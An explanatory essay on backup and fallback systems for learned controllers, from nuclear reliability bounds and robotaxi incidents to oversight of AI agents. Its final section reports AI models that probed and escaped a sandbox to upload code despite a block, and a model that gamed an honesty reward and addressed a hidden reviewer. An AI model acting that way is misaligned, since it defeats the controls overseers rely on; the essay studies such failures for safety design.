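Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor on their own. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary one is hard-wired, needs no software and does much less.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warns that one software design error could disable several redundant channels, and that some form of diversity may be necessary.

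The difficulty of assessing Sizewell B's protection led to a useful result for pairs of this kind. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) observed that a very simple channel might have no design faults. They call such a channel perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure. An assessor can't be certain that a channel is perfect but can assign a probability to it.

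Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability of system failure is then the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Because a design's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next, knowing that the simple channel has a flaw gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on a given demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

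This argument does not hold for two channels that are both certain to have faults. If one fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

The bound still leaves out causes common to both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, which gives approximately

C + pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, partly because British nuclear assessors do not accept claims below that figure for common causes. The table includes two of their cases and one with a much less reliable complex channel, such as a learned controller might be:

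| Complex channel fails | Simple channel is imperfect | Bound with C = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 chance in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,000 |

In the second row, pA × pB is only 1 in 100 million, but C makes the total a thousand times higher. Once both channels are reliable, the only way to improve the system is to reduce what the channels have in common.

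The result suits a learned controller in that engineers need to know only how often the network fails, not how it works, and they can measure the failure rate by testing. Littlewood and Rushby think such tests can support claims of failure rates as low as about 1 in 10,000, if each kind of case appears as often in the tests as in real use. Tests in Arizona would not meet that condition for a network used in Norway.

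The conditions on the backup are stricter. In a Simplex design, the simple channel has to include the monitor as well as the backup controller, since a perfect backup is useless if nothing switches to it in time. It is hard to argue that a monitor is perfect if it is itself a neural network. The backup also has to reach a safe state on every demand, even when the machine starts in an awkward position. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the channel is perfect, and the engineers have to replace it.

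The bound also averages over two possibilities. With pB at 1 in 100, there is a 99 percent chance that the backup never fails and a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw, which in the worst case makes it fail every time the complex channel does. If a company sells 10,000 robots with the same backup, either all of them have the flaw or none do.

Assessors are also unsure of pA and pB themselves, and a reason to doubt one channel, such as a sign that the engineers misunderstood the job, may be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, calculated how much this can matter. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95 percent confident that pB is below 1 in 100. If the assessor knows nothing more, the only safe bound on the system's failure probability is about 1 in 20,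 because the remaining 5 percent of doubt might apply to both channels at once, and both might then fail every time.

The assessor can get a much lower bound by ruling out the worst cases. If pA is certainly below 1 in 1,000 and pB is certainly below 1 in 10, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000 or less. A modest claim that an engineer can be sure of may therefore be more useful than a stronger claim that leaves a little doubt.

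### Faults that wait until the backup is needed

Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware faults to keep the mathematics simple. But a backup with a perfect design can still break or go out of adjustment, like the elevator tab on G-EZJK, and the fault may go unnoticed until someone tests the backup or needs it.

Suppose that a backup breaks at a rate of r times an hour and that engineers test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 hours. As long as rT is small, the share of time during which the backup is broken is about

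rT/2

Take a delivery robot whose backup breaks once in 10,000 hours on average. If a technician tests it every 1,000 hours, the backup is broken for

(1/10,000) × 1,000 / 2 = 0.05

or 5 percent of the time. If the robot's learned controller fails once in 1,000 hours, it will fail while the backup is broken about once in 20,000 hours. Testing every 100 hours reduces this to once in 200,000 hours.

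More frequent testing is not always better. If the robot keeps working during each test, and the test puts the backup out of action for half an hour, the share of time without a backup becomes

rT/2 + 0.5/T

| Time between tests | Time without a backup |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5.05% |
| 100 hours | 1% |
| 10 hours | 5.05% |

In this example, testing every 10 hours is as bad as testing every 1,000 hours. The best interval is even longer if the test can damage the backup, or if it endangers people, as the 737's check flights did.

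The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If the test misses a tenth of the faults in the robot's backup, those faults stay hidden until the backup has to take over. Over a working life of 20,000 hours, they alone would leave the robot without a working backup nearly 10 percent of the time, however often the technician ran the test.

Software does not wear out, but a change elsewhere in the machine can make its output wrong. If a mechanic moves a camera by a few centimetres, a backup that worked yesterday may misjudge distances. Engineers therefore need to test a software backup after each change to the machine as well as at regular intervals.

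### What a learned controller shares with its backup

A hand-written backup is different from a neural network, but the two usually run on the same machine and depend on many of the same parts.

| Shared part | How one fault can disable both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud covers the camera | Give the backup a sensor of another kind, such as radar |
| Maps | The map shows a road that has closed | Let the backup use only what its sensors detect |
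| Computer | The processor crashes or overheats | Run the backup on its own processor |
| Power | A fuse blows | Add a second battery, or brakes that a spring applies when power fails |
| Actuators | The steering motor jams | Provide another way to stop or turn |
| Specification | Both programs use the same wrong braking distance | Have another team work out the backup's limits from the possible accidents |

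Few machines can have a backup that is separate from the main system in every respect, so engineers have to choose which parts to separate. The 737's manual path shares almost everything with the powered one except the hydraulic supply, which is the part it has to replace. In a machine with a learned controller, the most likely failure is a mistake by a neural network. If a hand-written braking rule gets its list of obstacles from the same network that steers the car, the backup still depends on the part it is meant to replace.

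Adding a second sensor of the same type gives only limited protection. Ashmore and colleagues point out that two working sensors on one aircraft measure nearly the same situation, so the programs that use them receive nearly the same data. Nuclear engineers often go further and have their protection channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. The channels can also stop the reactor in different ways, for example with one dropping the control rods and the other adding a substance that absorbs neutrons.

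A separate processor needs some way to detect that the main one has stopped. A common solution is a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that raises an alarm if the main program doesn't send it a signal at fixed intervals. This catches a program that has crashed or become stuck in a loop, but not one that gives dangerous steering commands while still sending its signals on time.

Engineers can also create a dependence by accident when they try to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both of the computers that managed the fuel had faults, and the one the system had selected as the healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could have triggered a warning, but the warning computer ignored its signal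 unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the separate unit trigger a warning at any time.

The specification is the hardest connection between the two programs to remove, because somebody has to decide what both are for. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the requirements for the software it checks. In the A340, such a rule might have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed among the tanks, which would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

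But the rule itself can be wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was checking the aircraft's data for impossible values, and its designers had assumed that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees a second. When the aircraft rolled faster than that, the monitor treated the true readings as a fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. The monitor had worked as specified, so a second one built by another team to the same specification would have done the same.

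## Learned systems in service that fall back on hand-written rules

Reliability calculations leave out some problems that appear when a learned system is in daily use. Its backup may depend on staff who can answer only a limited number of calls at once, or it may bring a car to a safe stop that blocks an ambulance. Falling back on rules is simplest in a cooling plant, where rules ran the machinery before neural networks did. It is much harder in a car, because the traditional backup was a human driver.

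### Google's data-centre cooling

Cooling the computers in a data centre takes a lot of electricity. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. The operators had to apply the settings themselves, found this too much work and asked whether the system could do it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that applied the settings itself.

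Every five minutes, neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different settings would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence settings. From the rest, it picks those that should use the least energy within the operators' limits. The plant's local control system then checks the choice against its own limits before applying it.

The operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its usual rules and heuristics. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. They designed the transfer to avoid a jolt.

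Falling back costs energy. When the AI first took direct control, the plant used 12 percent less energy for each unit of cooling than it had in the past. Nine months later, the saving was about 30 percent. If the old rules perform as they did before, returning to them multiplies energy use by

1 / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 1.14

at launch and by

1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43

nine months later. The rules had not become any worse, but the AI had improved, so falling back now meant using 43 percent more energy instead of 14 percent. Operators under pressure to save electricity would have a growing reason to leave the AI on when they had doubts about it.

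Gamble and Gao do not say how many times the plant fell back on the rules, or describe a case in which it had to. Their account dates from 2018 and may not describe Google's data centres today. But the design has obvious strengths. The rules could already do the whole job, the operators knew them well, and a building's temperature changes slowly enough to allow an orderly transfer of control.

### Two driving systems in one car

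The chip company NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have put two driving systems in the new Mercedes CLA. One is a neural network that learned to drive from real and simulated data. The other is conventional software that runs beside it. NVIDIA says this second system adds redundancy and keeps the car within safe limits.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when confidence is low, an evaluator returns the car to a "simpler, safer guardrail system", as quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports instead that both systems propose a path and the car takes the safer and more comfortable one, which is usually the network's.

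If the car compares two paths all the time, the conventional system is in constant use and engineers can see how often its path would have been better. A car that switches only when confidence is low relies on its confidence measure to decide when to switch, and such measures can be poor at detecting failure.

RoboHorizon also reports that both systems run on a single chip, so an overheated processor could stop both. The driver is the last fallback if the conventional software fails too. The CLA's system is level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car.

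eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes a larger Mercedes, intended for robotaxi services, that also runs a learned system and a conventional one side by side. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so it needs a last resort other than a human driver.

Little public evidence yet supports either design. Huang expected the CLA system to launch in the US in the first quarter of 2026, while NVIDIA promised in its announcement that it would launch by the end of the year. The announcement includes no figures for how often the conventional software takes over or how well it drives alone. The CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, does not measure the handover between the two systems.

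### Checking a learned driver's plans

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pairs its learned driving system with a separate checker rather than a second complete driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes onboard software that verifies each path the learned model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the checker applies fixed limits from physics and traffic law but is itself based on AI. The checker is therefore only partly a hand-written backup. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" but doesn't explain what the car does after the checker rejects a path.

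Waymo's competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard on their own at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than its competitors, but, as Axios points out, it also has a commercial interest in persuading regulators to demand extra safeguards.

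Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, published a set of hand-written rules in 2017 for checking a car's plans. It calls them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap as

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the one ahead. The rule assumes that the front car brakes as hard as B, while the following car keeps accelerating at a for a response time t and then brakes at b. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The gap has to be at least

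10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 metres

If the gap shrinks below that, the following car has to brake, even if its planning software outputs a different action. The rule is short enough for anyone to inspect, so it is easy to see that its weak point is the assumed limit on the front car's braking. If the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 34 metres, and a following car that obeys the rule may hit the car in front.

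The rule also requires the other car's position, which neural networks usually estimate. To avoid shared mistakes, Mobileye builds one picture of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Handing control back to the driver

A car can ask a person to take over instead of carrying a complete second driving system. In a level 3 car, the driver may stop watching the road under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but has to take control when asked. A briefing for the California State Assembly lists one company with a permit to put such a car on the state's roads.

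Drivers can be slow to take back control. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment in which 26 people in a driving simulator took back control at 70 miles an hour. With no emergency to hurry them, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers respond faster when there is obvious danger. A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

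These figures measure when people start to act, which may be well before they understand the situation. The co-pilot of Air France Flight 447, for example, had his hand on the stick almost at once. Road-test data may also be too optimistic. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers a year in which test cars drove more than 9 million miles, and the department also collects reports of safety drivers taking control. But safety drivers are trained and paid to watch for trouble, unlike a car owner who has been reading a message.

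United Nations rules for level 3 motorway systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The learned system must therefore keep driving safely for ten seconds after alerting the driver, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres. That is reasonable if the car is approaching the end of the stretch of road where the system can operate, but ten seconds is far too long if the network has just stopped recognising the cars ahead, so the car needs an automatic backup as well as the driver.

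### Stopping as a safe state

If no person takes over, a self-driving car's usual last resort is to stop. California's regulations call the result a minimal risk condition, defined as a "low-risk operating condition" that the car enters when its driving system fails or a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. Waymo's first safety report (2017) listed it as the fallback.

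A car can reach this condition by braking in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving on to a parking space. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the company's safety plan, explains how its cars choose. They take into account parking law, the passenger's safety and convenience, and the congestion they might cause. They check for an open kerb and other road users, and use a detailed map. Waymo uses the same approach for an ordinary drop-off and for a stop after a problem.

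Because the method is the same for both, the cars use it thousands of times a day, so a fault in the stopping software is unlikely to stay hidden for long, unlike the badly set elevator tab on G-EZJK. But finding a good place to stop requires sensors, maps and software that can interpret a street. If those have failed, the car may be able to do little more than brake where it is.

Moving to the roadside can also do harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying stopped would have been much safer. Cruise later lost its permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a human operator.

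### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is safe only if other drivers can avoid it. Suppose that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a stationary car and then brakes at 5 m/s². The formula for stopping distance used earlier gives:

| Speed of the approaching car | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 13 m/s, on a city street | 36 metres |
| 30 m/s, on a freeway | 135 metres |

A driver coming round a bend on a freeway, or following a lorry that suddenly changes lane, may not see the stopped car from 135 metres away. Stopping in the lane therefore keeps the car from hitting anything, but creates a risk that another vehicle will hit it.

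Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars aim to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road. If the exit is 2 kilometres away and the car slows to 25 m/s, reaching it takes 80 seconds. The car still has to steer, follow the lane and monitor traffic during that time, so a backup that can only brake isn't enough.

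If a car stops in a freeway lane, Waymo's staff can sometimes move it remotely onto the shoulder. The safety plan limits this to very low speeds and very short distances. Moving the car requires a working connection to the staff, and the car is exposed to traffic until they move it.

A 737 cannot stop in flight, so manual reversion has to give the crew enough control to keep flying until they reach a runway. A car leaving a freeway also has to keep moving for a minute or two, while a delivery robot on an empty pavement can usually stop immediately.

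### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in uncertain cases, a car could send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it would wait for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sent a burst of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked for more detail. At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stopped, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout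 timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later.

The sequence below combines what Waymo (2026) told the CPUC with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights went dark, and the cars handled them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the burning substation that had caused the power cut and had to move a Waymo car out of the way |
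| 3:00 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because some of its own buildings had lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers took longer |
| 5:14 pm | The city sent out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delayed by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city received its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

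Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo warns that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 junctions would not show how often a dark traffic light stopped a car.

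A small shortage of staff can produce a long wait. Suppose that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait

150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes

These numbers are invented, since Waymo's filing does not include staffing figures. A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car can't reach another dark traffic light and send another request, but by then many junctions would be blocked.

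This was a common-cause failure, though it did not disable every car. Each car had a sensible fallback, which was to wait for a human to answer. But all the cars relied on the same group of people, and one event caused hundreds of cars to send requests at about the same time. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

The same event also strained the next layers of backup. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At one fire, a dispatcher was still waiting for Waymo to move a car 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car companies to avoid the area. The depots the cars were supposed to return to also had power problems.

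Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. That could have cut cars off from the staff completely, but in its filing Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

The city and Waymo disagree about how serious the effects were. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four. The city also counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It admits that its records were not made for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The delayed ambulance is better documented, because the dispatchers logged the times of their calls.

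A waiting car may have been safe for its passenger, but not for the patient waiting for the ambulance. The state's rules have a similar gap. According to a letter from the CPUC (2026), a driverless service needs a plan for minimising risk to its passengers. San Francisco also wants companies to prepare emergency plans that become more demanding as their fleets grow.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask less often. Both changes address this particular cause. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a driverless-car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake, which might block roads, cut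 mobile networks and darken traffic lights at once.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules adopted in April, some of which take effect later. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report cars that become stuck. They address many of the failures of that Saturday, but a car waiting for an answer still can't leave until someone responds.

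### Cars that should have stopped

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also paused its driverless freeway service in other states.

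A safe stop only helps if something triggers it. Waymo has not explained why its checker let the cars continue, but limits based on physics might well have allowed it, because a lane closed for roadworks can be wide, flat and empty. To reject the lane, the software has to recognise that the cones and signs mean it is closed, which requires the same sort of perception that the learned driver uses.

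The problem had also persisted after one attempt to fix it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled its software and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen similar incidents. It later resumed the rides.

The ban restricts the whole fleet to a simpler way of operating. The cars still run on city streets, where a stop is less dangerous, and Waymo tests on freeways with trained people at the wheel. To return to freeway service, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

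### A fighter flown by learned agents

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so its computers can make it fly like other aircraft. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the dogfights in April 2024.

The agents had to stay within safety limits written by engineers, and safety pilots on board could switch the agents off and fly the aircraft themselves. DARPA reported that the pilots never needed to do so during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 test flights.

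This is encouraging evidence for letting engineers change a learned controller quickly when it has a more trusted backup. It is weaker evidence about the backup itself, which was never used in the dogfights. The X-62A is also a research aircraft, and keeping two highly trained people ready to take over on every flight is expensive. When they do take over, the test ends but little else is lost, because they already know how to fly an F-16.

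### Where the rules came first

The table compares what each system falls back on.

| System | What triggers the change | What takes over | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | An operator's decision or a broken limit | The plant's older rules or a neutral state | An energy saving of about 30 percent |
| Mercedes CLA | Low confidence, or a better path from the other system | Conventional software, with the driver as last resort | Probably some skill in unusual situations |
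| Level 3 car | The end of the conditions it can handle, or a fault | The driver, or an automatic stop | The driver's free time, or the journey |
| Waymo | A fault, or conditions outside its limits | A safe stop, often with help from staff | The journey, and sometimes a traffic lane |
| X-62A | A pilot's decision or a broken limit | The safety pilot | The test |

Google had the easiest task because its engineers already had a backup. Hand-written rules had kept the plant cool for years, so there was good evidence that they worked, and the operators knew how they behaved. The X-62A also had an established backup, but it was a pilot rather than a set of rules.

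No set of hand-written rules had driven passengers around a large city before learned systems took over parts of the job. Conventional driving software exists, but much of it needs neural networks to locate pedestrians. Engineers can write a rule for braking at a set distance or for treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They have found it much harder to write rules for everything a driver does, so most driverless cars do less when a learned system fails.

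However, rules written for a plant's old chillers may not suit new ones, so having had rules first helps less over time unless the operators keep using and updating the rules.

### The case against a second system

A second system is expensive. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Huang put the work with Mercedes at several thousand people and at least five years. That estimate covered all the work, so the cost of the conventional software alone is unknown. Every change to the car's sensors or brakes now also has to work with both systems. Waymo's history supports the objection. The company replaced many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger networks because the older arrangement had become too hard to maintain as it grew.

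A backup can also become outdated without anyone noticing. In the early days of its service, Waymo wrote a procedure for confirming dark traffic lights as a precaution against a car making a mistake. The procedure worked in smaller power cuts. By December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for it, and the procedure helped to block a city's streets during a larger power cut.

The most serious objection is that the backup may cause accidents. For example, it might prevent nine out of ten crashes that the learned driver would otherwise have, but also take over needlessly ten times in every million miles, with one in 1,000 of those takeovers causing a crash.

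| Crashes by the learned driver without a backup | Prevented per million miles | Caused per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million miles | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The backup is obviously worth having with the worse driver, but with the better one the same backup causes slightly more crashes than it prevents. A company that keeps improving its network therefore has to keep improving the backup too, or eventually switch it off.

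But a company can't easily know when it has reached that point. To be 95 percent confident that its cars crash less than once in 100 million miles, it needs about 300 million miles without a crash. Waymo's fleet had driven a little over 200 million by the time of its August 2026 article, and its software changed many times over those miles. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is for cars with all their safeguards and doesn't measure how they would do without them.

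The second system can also be a small check rather than a complete driver. Mobileye's rule for a safe gap fits on one line, and Google's local control system only compares settings with a list of limits. Such checks take less work to maintain than a second driving system, and because they run all the time, they are less likely to decay unnoticed.

Parts that people use only in an emergency are harder to maintain. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies rehearse their emergency plans with the city, on the road where necessary. Rehearsals also cost money, but a realistic one would probably have shown Waymo that its staff could not answer so many cars at once.

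## AI agents whose work no simple rule can take over

A 737 pilot who loses hydraulic power still knows where the aircraft is going and why. But when a rule takes over from a neural network, the system loses whatever the network had inferred about the task. A delivery robot can still work after this loss, since a short rule is enough to steer it along a path. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser, usually can't, because no hand-written rule can finish a half-written program or identify what an angry customer wants.

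The 737's manual reversion is a good model for an agent that loses a tool. If its browser crashes, the agent can download the same page as plain text and carry on more slowly, with its judgement intact. But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions needs a backup for its judgement, because its tools all still work and it keeps using them.

### What can take over from an agent

| Fallback | What happens | What it requires |
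|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent does nothing more | Half-finished work that does no harm |
| Undo | The system returns to an earlier state | A saved copy, and no effects outside it |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent keeps working but can do less | Work that is still useful without them |
| Ask a person | Someone decides the next step | A person who is free and understands the task |
| Fixed procedure | A rule does a small part of the job | A part simple enough for a rule |

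Only the person might be able to finish the whole job.

Developers already use most of these. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a classifier that monitors agents during tests. If an agent tries to escape its sandbox, the isolated computing environment it is supposed to work in, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

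Anthropic has also used undo on a model in training. In February 2026, it noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks, since the model might otherwise have learned the same habits again.

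An agent that loses permission to change a company's database can still read it, find a fault and suggest a repair for someone else to carry out. But carrying out every suggestion by hand is a lot of work, as Google's operators found with its first cooling software.

Asking a person gets harder as the number of agents grows. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent asked one question an hour and each answer took two minutes, the company would need

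10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 people

to do nothing but answer. Each of them would also have to understand work that an agent had been doing for hours, which is hard to do in two minutes.

Many safeguards block a forbidden action or ask for approval of a sensitive one, but leave the same agent in charge with the same goal. OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to upload its work to GitHub, a website for sharing code, although its sandbox blocked outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and made the upload. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days.

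Fixed procedures work best for software that is already running. If an agent installs a new version of a website and the number of errors doubles, a simple rule can reinstall the old version. Customers get a working website back, but the improvement the agent was supposed to make is still not done.

### Halfway through a database migration

Stopping an agent is not always safe. In an invented example, an online shop stores a million prices in dollars, and an engineer asks an agent to convert them to cents. The agent starts a script that multiplies each price by 100, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 prices a second. When the script finishes, the agent will switch the website to a version that reads cents.

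After ten minutes, a monitor raises an alarm and halts both the agent and the script. The database now holds 600,000 prices in cents and 400,000 in dollars. The website still reads every price as dollars, so a converted $20 shirt costs $2,000. If someone switches the website to cents, an unconverted $20 shirt costs 20 cents. The shop worked before the agent began, and would have worked again if the agent and the script had run for another seven minutes.

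| What happens next | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything stays as it is | 600,000 prices are a hundred times too high |
| Someone divides the converted prices by 100 | The old prices return, if a record shows which ones the script converted |
| Someone restores last night's copy of the database | The prices are right, but today's orders are gone |
| The script finishes and the website switches to cents | The migration is complete, if the agent's plan was sound |

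Without a record of the conversion, nobody can tell whether 2000 is the price of a $20 shirt in cents or a $2,000 sofa in dollars.

The best choice depends on why the monitor raised the alarm. If it was a false alarm, the shop should finish the job. If the agent had confused prices with stock numbers, finishing would make things worse. A monitor that detects something unusual can't necessarily distinguish these cases, so a person may have to investigate while shirts are priced at $2,000.

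Halting the agent may not halt the script, because a script running on the database's own server can continue after the language model stops producing output. The script would then convert all one million prices, but the halted agent would not switch the website.

Database engineers had good answers to much of this problem long before language models existed. One is the transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as a single change. If anything interrupts a transaction, the database restores the old values without waiting for anyone to diagnose the fault, just as the 737's bypass valves open automatically. But a transaction covering all of the agent's changes may stop the shop's staff from changing prices until it ends, and it can't take back an email the agent has already sent to customers.

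A better plan is for the agent to leave the dollar prices alone and fill an empty column with prices in cents. The website reads the dollar column until the cents column is complete. Any price that staff change in the meantime has to go into both columns, but the shop would still work if the agent stopped at any moment.

This is close to Black-Box Simplex, in which the machine always has an approved plan that ends somewhere safe. For an agent, most of the work of preparing such a plan has to happen before the task begins. An engineer can't write a rule that performs every migration, but can write one that blocks the agent from overwriting data unless a copy exists.

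### Handing the job to another language model

Since no rule can finish the agent's work, a second language model seems the obvious replacement. It works well if the first model is simply unavailable, because a power cut at one company's data centre, for example, doesn't make another company's model any worse.

Using a second model as a backup works much less well if the first has made a mistake. For example, an agent converting a shop's prices to cents might have instructions that wrongly describe every price as being in dollars, when 20,000 of them came from a supplier that already used cents. The agent would multiply those prices by 100 along with the rest. A second model with the same instructions would probably do the same, or approve the result if its job was to check. An employee who remembered that the supplier used cents would catch the mistake.

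Besides sharing instructions, two models may have learned from many of the same web pages and may use the same search tool, which gives both the same outdated manual. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn in *GURU* that a second model reviewing the first often shares the first one's "training lineage and blind spots". Two language models may well be less independent than the separately written programs that often failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

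The second model also has to take over partway through the task. It may adopt the assumption that caused the trouble if it reads the first model's notes, but without them it has to work out what the first model did from a half-changed database.

An engineer can reduce the overlap in errors by choosing a backup model from another company, writing separate instructions for it and giving it different tools. The engineer should measure how much this helps on the task itself, because two models that rarely make the same mistake in arithmetic may still misread the same ambiguous request.

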